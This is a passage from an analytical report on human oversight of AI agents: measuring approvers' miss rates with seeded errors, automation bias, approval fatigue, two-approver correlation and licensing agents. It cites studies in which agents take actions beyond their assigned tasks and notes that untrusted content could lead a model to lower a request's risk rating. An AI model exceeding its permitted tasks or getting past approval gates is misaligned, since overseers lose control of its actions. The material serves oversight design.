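| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The miss rate a company can accept depends on the risk class, so the most dangerous actions need the longest tests. A test with 14 seeded errors might be enough for customer emails, but the company might want 149 for permission changes on the live database.

The 95% confidence level limits the chance of passing a poor approver, but a good approver can still fail. An engineer who misses an average of one harmful request in 200 has a 47% chance of catching all 149. If the company instead allows one miss in a test of 236 harmful requests, the same engineer has a 67% chance of passing. The company has to choose the rule before testing, because the 95% no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the engineer passes.

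The test also takes a long time. If the engineer reviews 20 permission changes a week and two of them contain seeded errors, getting through 149 errors takes about 75 weeks. Seeding half of the changes shortens this to 15 weeks, but the engineer then learns to expect an error in every other change, which is nothing like the real job.

The company could reach 149 cases sooner by pooling the results of five engineers, but a perfect joint score would show only that their average miss rate is low. One of them could still be much worse than the rest. The cases also have to differ, because an engineer who spots the same oversized role 149 times might still miss a command that quietly disconnects the monitoring system.

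### Experts and non-experts reading scans

Doctors who read scans with AI provide some of the clearest evidence on whether expertise protects people from a machine's mistakes. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without. The order of the two rounds was random, with a 14-day break between them. The correct diagnosis came from surgery if the patient had it, and otherwise from a panel of three senior specialists.

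The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI's help, but they still made 290 mistakes. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had given the right answer without it. Wang and colleagues classify these cases as automation bias.

Their published breakdown lets us approximate the two rates an employer needs. When the AI was right, the clinicians were wrong less than 1% of the time, compared with about 12% when they read the same scans unaided. When the AI was wrong, they were wrong about 33% of the time, compared with 23% unaided. Their miss rate was therefore about a third, but their overall accuracy was still 96.4% because the AI was wrong on only about 9% of the scans.

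Some of the 132 mistakes probably had little to do with the AI, because people don't always give the same answer to a hard case twice. In about 60 readings, clinicians who had been wrong without the AI gave the right answer when the AI was wrong, so they must have changed their minds for some other reason. The rise from 23% to 33% is a fairer measure of the harm the AI's mistakes did.

| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Times the AI misled each clinician, in 200 scans |
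|---|---|---|---|
| 9 sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% | 1.6 |
| 16 sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 3.1 |
| 15 other orthopaedic specialists | 79.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |

Expertise helped only when it was in the right subject. Like the experts, the orthopaedic specialists had five to ten years of experience after residency, but they had no systematic training in sports medicine. Without the AI, they did worse than trainees with one to three years of experience, and the AI misled them nearly three times as often as it misled the experts. With the AI, the three groups looked almost equally accurate. An employer who saw only the assisted results could easily conclude that members of any group would be adequate reviewers.

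Even among the experts, 14 of the 33 remaining mistakes followed the pattern of automation bias. Wang and colleagues had warned the clinicians not to rely completely on the AI and displayed its confidence beside each diagnosis, yet the AI misled them most often when that confidence was low. They then interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI had misled them. Overseers who tell an auditor that they are aware of automation bias may therefore be sincere and still be affected by it.

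Studies from hospital practice are less encouraging about adding AI to expert judgement. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham found in nearly 10,000 head scans that radiologists were less accurate at detecting bleeding with an AI tool than without it. The radiologists alone were also more accurate than the tool alone. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relationship between a radiologist's experience and how often they agreed with the AI. This doesn't show that experience is useless, since agreement measures neither kind of mistake.

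Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the AI's diagnosis where it is most likely to mislead. They estimated that hiding it for 16 of the 200 scans would cut the misleading cases from 132 to 77 and the helpful corrections only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would fall by just 25, to 265. They based this estimate on each clinician's unaided answers for those 16 scans and didn't test the change on the clinicians. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues have since studied a similar remedy for predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients, in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026).

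An approval gate has to show the approver the proposed action, but it could hide the agent's explanation until the approver has read the command and formed an opinion.

### Frequent prompts and rare errors

Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that comes from answering too many requests. Some users respond by turning the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A company that measures miss rates should also count the actions that never reached its approvers.

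Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful with those that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assigned tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

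People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the excessive ones and 94.1% of the necessary ones. For a second group, a model screened the actions and showed people only 10, including all 7 excessive ones. This group approved 46.1% of the excessive actions. A third group first wrote their own rules for when the agent should ask, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that their rules required the agent to ask about. The third group's figure isn't fully comparable, because it leaves out actions that people's rules had already allowed or forbidden, and because Yan recruited some of that group later. Still, showing people fewer prompts didn't lower the share of excessive actions they approved in this study.

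The study was probably too short to produce much fatigue, since people who judged every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18. Also, not all 7 excessive actions were clearly errors. In the first group, 88% of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the group's approval rate for excessive actions falls from 40% to 32%. Anyone building a seeded-error test should check that competent people agree the planted action is bad.

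The rarity of errors may affect whether people catch them more than the number of prompts does. Most of Anthropic's testers failed to refuse the one dangerous command planted among their routine requests. In Yan's study, 7 of 18 actions were excessive, and people who judged all 18 approved fewer than half of the excessive ones. The two studies differed in many other ways, so they can't show that rarity caused the difference. But people plausibly look harder when they have recently found an error, and a test with many errors would then overstate how well approvers catch them in ordinary work.

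### How much depends on the interface

An approver's measured miss rate depends partly on the screen they use. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, each offering more help than the last.

| What the screen showed | Miss rate | False veto rate | Median time per decision |
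|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would cause | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

In one case, a user told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file. The first screen did not indicate that the agent had built the file from raw invoices. The last screen quoted the user's instruction and showed where the file's contents came from.

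With better information, the volunteers missed less than half as many unsafe actions. They also blocked more sound ones, so general suspicion may explain part of the improvement, but misses fell by 31 percentage points while false vetoes rose by only 6. Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. Reorganising them appeared to reduce misses by a further 8 points, but after adjustment the plausible range was from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase.

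Reorganising the facts made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with the plain log and the same number with the improved screen. The experiment supplied correct statements about what each action would cause, but in a separate test, the software that generates those statements detected 89.2% of violations. In real use, an approver would therefore sometimes see a reassuring screen for a harmful action.

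A 31-point difference between screens is large enough to hide the difference between two employees. If the example company tests its senior engineer with the full log and its junior engineer with one-line descriptions, it will learn very little about either. It should test both on the screen they will use, and test them again if that screen changes.

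## Rules for assigning approvers to action classes

The acceptable miss rate for an approver depends on the class of action. A support clerk who lets through one bad email in ten may be adequate, while an engineer who lets through one bad permission change in ten probably isn't. A company therefore needs a rule that sets the acceptable miss rate for each class, and the published tiering schemes don't include one. The rule below is new, and no company has tested it. It uses standard expected-loss reasoning, as CASEL does.

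### How low the miss rate has to be

The rule needs four quantities for each class of action:

- p is the chance that a proposed action is harmful.
- L is the average loss if a harmful action goes through.
- m is the approver's miss rate, which the company can estimate with seeded errors.
- t is the average loss per proposed action that the company will tolerate.

The company loses money only if an action is harmful and the approver misses it, so the average loss per proposed action is p × m × L. The approver qualifies if

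p × m × L ≤ t

which is the same as

m ≤ t ÷ (p × L)

Suppose the example company's agent writes emails that offer customers refunds. One in 100 is harmful (p = 0.01), a harmful one costs £500 on average, and the company will tolerate an average loss of £1 per email. With no approver, it would lose an average of £5 per email, so the highest acceptable miss rate for an approver is 1 ÷ 5, or 20% of harmful emails.

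For changes to database permissions, suppose p is also 0.01, but a harmful change costs £50,000 and the company will tolerate an average loss of £10 per change. With no approver, it would lose an average of £500 per change, so the approver's miss rate can be at most 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. The company tolerates ten times as much loss per change as per email, but a bad change costs 100 times as much as a bad email, so the maximum miss rate is a tenth as high.

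If t is at least as large as p × L, even someone who approved everything would qualify. The company can then let the agent act without asking.

### False vetoes and delay

An approver who blocks everything would pass this test, so the company also has to count the cost of blocking and delaying sound actions. Let f be the false veto rate, V the cost of blocking a sound action, and w the cost of the approver's time and the delay. The full cost per proposed action is

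C = p × m × L + (1 − p) × f × V + w

The company should choose the person with the lowest C among those who qualify. If C is higher than p × L for all of them, approval costs more on average than it saves.

Suppose the support clerk misses 12% of harmful refund emails and the finance director misses 18%, so both qualify. Each wrongly blocks 5% of sound emails, which costs £10 each time, and takes two minutes per email, which costs £0.60 for the clerk and £3 for the director. Including losses from missed harmful emails, the full cost per email is about £1.70 for the clerk and £4.40 for the director. If emails also wait hours for the director, at a cost of £1 each, the director's total rises to £5.40, which is more than the £5 per email the company would lose by sending them unreviewed.

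In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning to decide how much of an agent's work people should review. They set a reliability target, find the policy that meets it with the least human review, and check that policy on new cases. They tested this with 16 agent systems on 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach a target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and the other 29.6%.

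An agent's error rate doesn't determine how much review the agent needs, because reviewers can only correct the wrong answers that reach them. Chatrath and colleagues' method also depends on how often reviewers get the answer right. A company that hasn't measured this rate has to assume one.

### Matching four people to four actions

The next table applies the rule to the example company, and all its figures are invented. Each person's percentage is the highest miss rate that is plausible given their test results, which is safer to use than the rate measured in the test.

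| | Search one customer's record | Email offering a refund | Pay a supplier | Change database permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss with no approver (p × L) | £0.50 | £5 | £100 | £500 |
| Tolerated loss (t) | £0.50 | £1 | £5 | £10 |
| Highest acceptable miss rate | No approver needed | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Support clerk | Not needed | 12%, qualifies | 40% | 90% |
| Accounts clerk | Not needed | 25% | 4%, qualifies | 90% |
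| Senior engineer | Not needed | 30% | 35% | 1.5%, qualifies |
| Finance director | Not needed | 18%, qualifies | 10% | 85% |

The finance director is responsible for the budget but doesn't qualify to check supplier payments. If a large payment needs approval from both the director and the accounts clerk, the company should still rely only on the clerk to catch a false bank account.

A person can miss some faults more often than others, even within the same kind of work. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted medication hazards, doctors were more likely to notice a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates and choosing the right syringe. If a class of actions includes very different faults, the company may need to divide the class or ask two people to check its actions.

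### Requiring two approvers

A company can let an action go ahead only if two people approve it. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. In practice, some errors are harder to spot than others, so the two will tend to miss the same ones. If they have equal miss rates and r is the correlation between their misses, the joint miss rate is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

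The two people's misses are independent when r is 0, but when r is 1 the second person misses everything the first one does and adds no protection. With m = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% rate for independent approvers. These two people could jointly approve supplier payments, which have a limit of 5%, but not permission changes, which have a limit of 2% and would require a correlation of about 0.11 or less.

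Engineers who estimate the risk of human error in nuclear plants face the same problem. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) has five levels of dependence between two people's errors, from zero to complete. At the low level, once one person has failed, the other's chance of failing moves 5% of the way from its usual value to certainty, which corresponds to r = 0.05. But Yang and Park point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP's original values were assumptions.

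Some measured correlations are much higher. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between models. These figures cover all right and wrong answers, not only missed fakes, so they are a rough guide to r. If two AI checkers each missed 10% of harmful actions and had a correlation of 0.75, they would jointly miss 7.8%, so adding the second would hardly help. Two models from the same family may be an especially poor combination because they share much of their training, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues.

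The formula also assumes that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this with a visual search task modelled on breast screening. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched images alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. Cymek found no loss of effort when the second person couldn't see what the first had marked, but the second person spent less time searching when the marks were visible. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

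Pairs don't always do better than people working alone. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures. In a simulated chemical plant, people in pairs each checked so much less that a pair's combined checks did not significantly exceed those of one person working alone.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that nurses performed the required check anywhere from about half the time to nearly always, and that earlier reviews found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study that observed nurses on children's wards, reports that some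 satisfied a two-signature rule with checks that were "performative at best". One nurse said of a familiar dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no point in repeating the check.

A company that requires two approvers should hide the first approver's decision from the second until the second has decided. It should also choose approvers who have different knowledge but can each judge the action, because they are less likely to miss the same errors.

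Requiring two approvers can also make testing easier. If r is 0.3, two engineers who each miss just under 6% of harmful permission changes would jointly meet the 2% limit. Each would need to catch about 50 seeded errors without a miss, compared with 149 for an engineer who approves alone. But the company pays for two reviews and blocks more sound requests. If each engineer independently blocks 5% of sound requests, the pair will block nearly 10%.

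### Passing a request to a specialist

A company can save a specialist's time by having someone else review requests first and refer the difficult ones. Suppose a junior engineer approves 1% of harmful permission changes, refers 30% to the senior engineer and blocks the rest. If the senior engineer misses 2% of the harmful requests referred, the combined miss rate is

0.01 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.016

or 1.6%, which is within the limit. The junior engineer might miss far more than 2% if forced to decide every request alone. The arrangement works because they recognise most of the requests they can't judge.

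The company has to measure the senior engineer's miss rate on referred requests, which are harder than average. If that rate is 5%, the combined rate is 2.5% and the arrangement fails, even if the senior engineer easily meets the limit on ordinary requests. Surgical records have the same problem, since attendings tend to keep the harder operations.

Permission to approve or block a request shouldn't automatically include permission to rewrite it. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested AI reviewers in two simulated settings and found that letting them overrule an agent could either correct its decisions or spoil good ones. An explicit menu of actions stopped one of the two models tested from spoiling good decisions, but that model then also declined useful interventions. Human specialists may behave differently, but the qualification rule doesn't account for an approver who edits a sound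 request into a harmful one. The company can address this by treating an edited request as a new one that a second qualified person must approve.

### Workload limits and absent approvers

An approver's miss rate applies only to the workload at which the company measured it. Suppose the accounts clerk has two hours a day to review payments and needs four minutes for each, so the clerk can review 30 a day. At that rate, the clerk misses 4% of harmful payments, which is within the 5% limit. If the agent proposes 40 payments a day, 100 will be waiting for review after ten working days. The clerk could clear them by reviewing 60 a day, but might then miss 9% of harmful payments and no longer qualify as an approver.

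Reid and colleagues recommend workload limits that differ by risk tier. They also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent or revoke its access to tools. An overloaded reviewer could then stop the flow of requests instead of approving them faster. If a company ignores its limit, the agent gains freedom that nobody decided to give it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that when approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy says.

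The table also shows that the company depends on one engineer for permission changes and one clerk for payments, so it needs a plan for holidays and illness. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of a second nurse as one reason nurses skip double checks. Even if software prevents approvers from skipping a check, someone must still be available to do it.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* allows a request that nobody answers in time to go to a secondary reviewer or to management, or to default to a safe option, usually blocking the action. Sending it to management is risky if the managers aren't qualified. If the finance director approved permission changes with a miss rate of 85%, the average loss would be 0.01 × 0.85 × £50,000, or £425 per change. The company should wait until morning if doing so would cost £60 of an analyst's time.

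When waiting costs more than that, or delay is dangerous, the company may be able to approve a smaller version of the action, such as read-only access to one table until morning. This lowers L, so someone with a higher miss rate may qualify to approve it. For real emergencies, the company can record the exception under a separate code, as Veterans Affairs does.

### Fixed tables or case-by-case judgement

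A fixed table is easy to check because an auditor can compare each approval with the list of qualified people and find every breach. It also protects an overworked employee from a manager who wants an exception. But the accounts clerk's 4% is an average over many payments, so it doesn't show whether the clerk can judge an unusual invoice in a foreign currency.

The surgical evidence supports case-by-case judgement, since patients did well when attendings chose which operations to leave to residents. But attendings sometimes gave residents too much autonomy, and discretion lets people drop safeguards when they are busy, as the nurses did.

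*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what normally keeps human discretion in check, including supervision, separation of duties and the prospect of losing one's job. Much of this would apply to a team leader who chose approvers case by case, but not to a language model, which an attacker could also try to manipulate. AWS advises against relying on a model to classify a request's risk if the model is exposed to the same untrusted content as the request, because that content could cause it to lower the risk level.

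A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum qualification for each action class and allow stricter requirements for individual requests. The table would list the accounts clerk as the only person who may approve supplier payments. If an invoice looked odd, the clerk, the agent's user or an automated check could require a second approver. Nobody could lower the requirement for a single request, however urgent. A manager who thought it too strict would have to change the table, with a recorded reason and a second person's agreement.

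This compromise allows only half of the discretion that attendings have. An attending can give an exceptional resident more freedom on the spot, but the company would have to wait for a formal decision. The delay probably matters little if the company can update the table within a few days, but it could matter a lot in work where most requests are urgent. Cautious approvers may also refer too many requests. If the clerk asks for a second opinion on half of all payments, the company should find out whether the clerk needs training or the class is too broad.

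### Where the rule can go wrong

#### Guesses about p and L

The rule's result is only as accurate as the company's guesses for p and L. If harmful refund emails are twice as common as the company thinks, the highest acceptable miss rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the support clerk no longer qualifies.

A short record provides little evidence about p. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that a second AI model rechecked 40 judgements and agreed with all of them, and notes that even this result is consistent with a disagreement rate of about 7%. A company that has seen 40 permission changes, none of them harmful, can't rule out a p of 7% either. If p were 7%, the highest acceptable miss rate would be about 0.3%, not 2%. The company would need to see 299 changes without a harmful one to be 95% confident that p was below 1%.

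#### Rare disasters

A few extreme losses can account for most of L. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful permission changes would cost £5,000 each, and the other would cost about £4.5 million. The average is £50,000, and 90% of it comes from that one change. A company that had only seen the ordinary cases would estimate L at £5,000 and accept a miss rate of 20%, ten times higher than it should.

An average also treats a loss that would bankrupt the company as just a larger version of one it can absorb. Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation add a separate limit on its worst losses. A simple version would limit the yearly chance that the engineer approves a disastrous change. If the company makes 1,000 permission changes a year, one proposal in 10,000 is disastrous and the engineer misses 2% of those, the chance is about one in 500 a year. The directors would have to decide whether they could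 accept that. The engineer may also miss disasters at a different rate from routine faults, so the seeded errors should include some disasters.

#### Losses that add up

The rule limits the loss per action, so the total can grow without anyone breaking it. At £1 per email, the company accepts an average loss of £10,000 a year on 10,000 emails, and £40,000 if the agent starts sending 40,000. The company can avoid this by setting t to a yearly budget divided by the expected number of actions. With a budget of £10,000 and 40,000 emails, t falls to £0.25, and the approver can miss at most 5% of harmful emails.

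A budget doesn't help if an agent leaks a database through many small uploads. According to Surapani and colleagues, organisations can currently detect such leaks only in later audits.

#### A better agent and a worse approver

Updates to an agent can make its errors rarer, which lowers p, and the approver may then miss a larger share of them. Cymek notes that airport scanners add fake threats to X-ray images partly for this reason.

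Suppose an update to the agent halves the share of harmful permission changes from 1% to 0.5%. If the engineer's miss rate stayed at 2%, the average loss would fall from £10 to £5 per change. But if the engineer now sees fewer errors, and the remaining ones are subtler, the miss rate might rise to 5%. The average loss would then be £12.50, so the company would be worse off than before the update. After a major update, the company should measure both the share of harmful changes and the miss rate again.

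### Relaxing approval as an agent's record grows

If an agent performs well for long enough, the company may no longer need to approve everything it does. The Singapore Consensus companion report supports relaxing approval for reliable agents, and the qualification rule shows how much evidence this would take. Without an approver, every harmful action goes through, so m is 1 and the condition becomes

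p ≤ t ÷ L

For refund emails, p would have to be at most 0.2%. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need 1,497 consecutive emails that a careful check found to be sound, which would take less than two months at 200 emails a week. For permission changes, p would have to be at most 0.02%, which would require almost 15,000 sound changes in a row, or more than 14 years at 20 changes a week. A company can therefore gather enough evidence to drop approval for frequent, minor actions, but hardly ever for rare, serious ones.

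*PegasusAI Studio*'s developers would want evidence that an agent can reliably resubmit repaired scientific workflows without human correction before letting it do so unattended.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a more detailed procedure in which an agent earns autonomy for one skill at a time and a person must authorise each promotion. To qualify, the agent must need correction less often than it did three review periods earlier, and its correction rate must be below a set threshold. If quality falls, the software demotes the agent automatically. Read literally, the requirement for improvement would block an agent that had never needed correction, because its rate could not fall. Weber and Taneja's small pilot tested how to score and restore the quality of an agent's answers, but didn't establish whether promoted agents are safe.

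They also acknowledge that a low correction rate may come from a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, and recommend planting errors to check for this. An approver who misses half of the harmful actions will make the agent look twice as safe as it is. To judge the agent's record, the company should have someone else re-examine a random sample of approved actions without time pressure.

A company can review a random share of actions instead of all or none of them. Suppose a careful audit of about 1,000 refund emails finds no harmful ones, so the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such emails are harmful. Sending them all unreviewed could still lose the company an average of £1.50 per email, which is above its £1 limit. If the support clerk reviews a random 38% of the emails and misses 12% of the harmful ones among those, the average loss stays just below £1.

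*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the share of actions to review that minimizes total cost, based on the cost of a review and the expected harm from an unreviewed action, including harm from compounding errors. That share is about a fifth when the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, 92% when it is 80% of the review cost, and 100% when it exceeds the review cost. The formula assumes that a review prevents all the harm. An approver with a miss rate of m prevents only a share 1 − m of it, so the formula overstates the value of reviews by approvers who miss a lot.

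AWS also describes letting a reviewer approve a narrow pattern once, so that the agent can repeat it. The accounts clerk might allow monthly payments of up to £300 to one supplier's existing bank account. AWS says such permissions should be specific and revocable, and should exclude higher-risk actions or require regular reconfirmation. A single mistake could affect every payment that fits the pattern, so the company should base L on all of them and may need a more reliable approver than for one payment.

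An agent's record applies only to the version that produced it. *Soei* (2026), a design for monitoring coding agents, would withdraw autonomy automatically if a model upgrade made an agent's results worse. The company would then need its approvers again at short notice, perhaps after they had reviewed very little for months. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people, even when an agent could handle them, so that people keep the skills to oversee it.

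## Actions that no available person can judge

An attending can usually perform the operation that a resident is learning, and so can notice a mistake and take over. The medical comparison fails most seriously here, because an agent may be more skilled than anyone available to supervise it. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. On new tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeed about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the example company's agent writes better database code than its senior engineer, the company may have nobody who can review a difficult change, even if it has tested its staff carefully.

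Models still do worse where success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An approver can sometimes judge an action without having the skill to produce it. If an agent plans a delivery route 4% shorter than the best a dispatcher could find, the dispatcher can still check that it visits every address and add up the distances. Actions are difficult to judge when checking them takes as much skill as producing them, as with a long program whose faults appear only in rare conditions.

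### Copies, updates and speed

A badly trained resident endangers patients at one hospital, but copies of one model can have the same fault at every hospital that uses it. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of using a practitioner with a particular dangerous fault. On average, one hospital will have the fault, whether the practitioners are people or software. If they are people trained separately, the chance that more than five hospitals have it is below one in 1,000. If they are copies of one model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 have it. Hospitals that use the model differently may not all suffer the same harm, but the absence of harm at one is little evidence that the others are safe.

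A resident's abilities also change slowly enough for supervisors to notice, whereas a medical device that uses generative AI can change overnight. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on these devices. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device's behaviour can change when someone alters its model, its instructions or the way it retrieves information. If another company supplies the model, an update can change the device's behaviour without any decision by the hospital.

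An agent can also work faster than a person can review. If it spends an hour on work that would take an engineer three days, an approver with ten minutes can check only a sample of it. Giving the approver more time helps if they are able to understand the work, but it also removes much of the reason for using the agent.

### Licensing the agent

If nobody can judge each action, an organisation can instead test the agent and limit what it may do. This approach treats the agent as the trainee. Two groups of health policy researchers have worked out how it might apply to clinical AI in the United States.

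Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra proposed the first scheme in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a summary of it. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed the second in *JAMA* in April 2026, and Bergman explained it in an interview with Penn LDI.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
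| Entry test | Technical tests of defined competencies | Scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams |
| Supervised period | A pilot in nationally accredited "implementation centers" | A set volume of patients in the clinic, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
| What the licence covers | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy, with guidance on supervising each function | A defined scope in one setting, such as taking histories and suggesting next steps but not prescribing alone |
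| Staying licensed | Updated tests every year and reports on clinical performance | Renewal every one or two years, with continued monitoring |
| Authority | A new federal digital licensing board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, which Congress would create and developers' fees would fund |
| Responsibility for harm | The supervising clinician and the institution for riskier functions, and the developer where the AI has more autonomy | The institution using the AI "carries real responsibility" |

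Bressman and colleagues are more specific about liability. The medical news site Medical Dialogues reports that developers would be responsible even for malpractice in the lower-risk functions their AI performs with some autonomy. It also reports that clear rules of this kind could help insurers offer cover. Bergman tells institutions to set up an oversight body, test the AI on their own patients and plan how to escalate cases, but these duties of care don't settle how an institution and a developer would divide the cost of an injury.

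The first scheme makes the clinician liable for the riskiest functions, on the assumption that a supervising clinician can judge them. If the AI is better than the clinician at one of those functions, the clinician could be liable for an error they couldn't prevent. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with the proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call liability "a thorny question" that the scheme leaves unresolved.

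The two schemes also differ over what to license. According to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, developers in Bressman and colleagues' scheme would obtain a licence for the base model. Hospitals would then vet each use locally and could withdraw permission. Bergman argues that clinical risk arises mainly where an institution deploys the model, and would license the AI for a particular setting. Bergman's approach seems safer for companies, because the same model can do far more damage with a tool that changes permissions than with one that searches records. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not propose policy, also favours testing the finished product in its intended configuration over testing the underlying model alone.

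Licensing needs someone who can judge the agent's performance during the supervised period. Clinicians can do that if the AI is roughly as good as they are. If it is much better, they may mark a correct but unfamiliar decision as a mistake. They can avoid this by judging results, which doesn't require following the AI's reasoning. For example, Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

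Judging by results requires many similar cases whose outcomes appear quickly. This works for insulin doses but not for the example company's permission changes, because the company makes only about 20 a week and harm can stay hidden for months. Annual tests also leave each update untested until the next test. The FDA's paper suggests repeating tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of real cases, and monitoring for declines in performance. These measures would shorten the time an update goes unchecked but not eliminate it.

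### Splitting an action into parts

A company can divide the review of a complicated action among several people who each understand part of it, so that no one has to understand all of it. Suppose an agent proposes to move customer records to a new database. A support clerk could say which staff need to see which records, an engineer could check the backup, and a data protection specialist could decide whether the new supplier may hold the data.

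This works only if the whole is safe whenever each part is. Faults can also lie between the parts. For example, the engineer may approve a backup that contains every record, unaware that the specialist approved the move on condition that the old supplier kept no copies. If a share g of harmful proposals have faults that no part reveals, and the reviewers miss a share m of the other harmful proposals, the overall miss rate is

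g + (1 − g) × m

With g at 5% and m at 2%, the result is 6.9%, above the company's 2% limit for permission changes. Even perfect reviewers would miss 5%, so someone has to check how the parts fit together, and that person may need the expertise the company lacks.

Splitting can also produce more parts than any reviewer could read. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 comes in 175,187 files.

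### Checking the result by machine

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at ten seconds per line would take more than 20 years of full-time work.

The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they explain how they established four things:

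1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in the library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the library's statement.
4. Several separately written programs checked the logic of the proof.

People had to judge the short statement but could leave the proof to machines. The third step matters because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would have been worthless. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the author had not added the conclusion as an assumption. One of the independent checkers finished in under 28 minutes.

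The communities also guarded against faults in the checkers. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy of the files, so any malicious code in the originals could not have interfered.

A company can check some of its agent's actions in a similar way. Let A be the complete list of who can do what in the database before a permission change, and let B be the list afterwards. If the request is to let one analyst read the billing table, the company can apply the change to a test copy and have software confirm that

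B = A + {the analyst may read the billing table}

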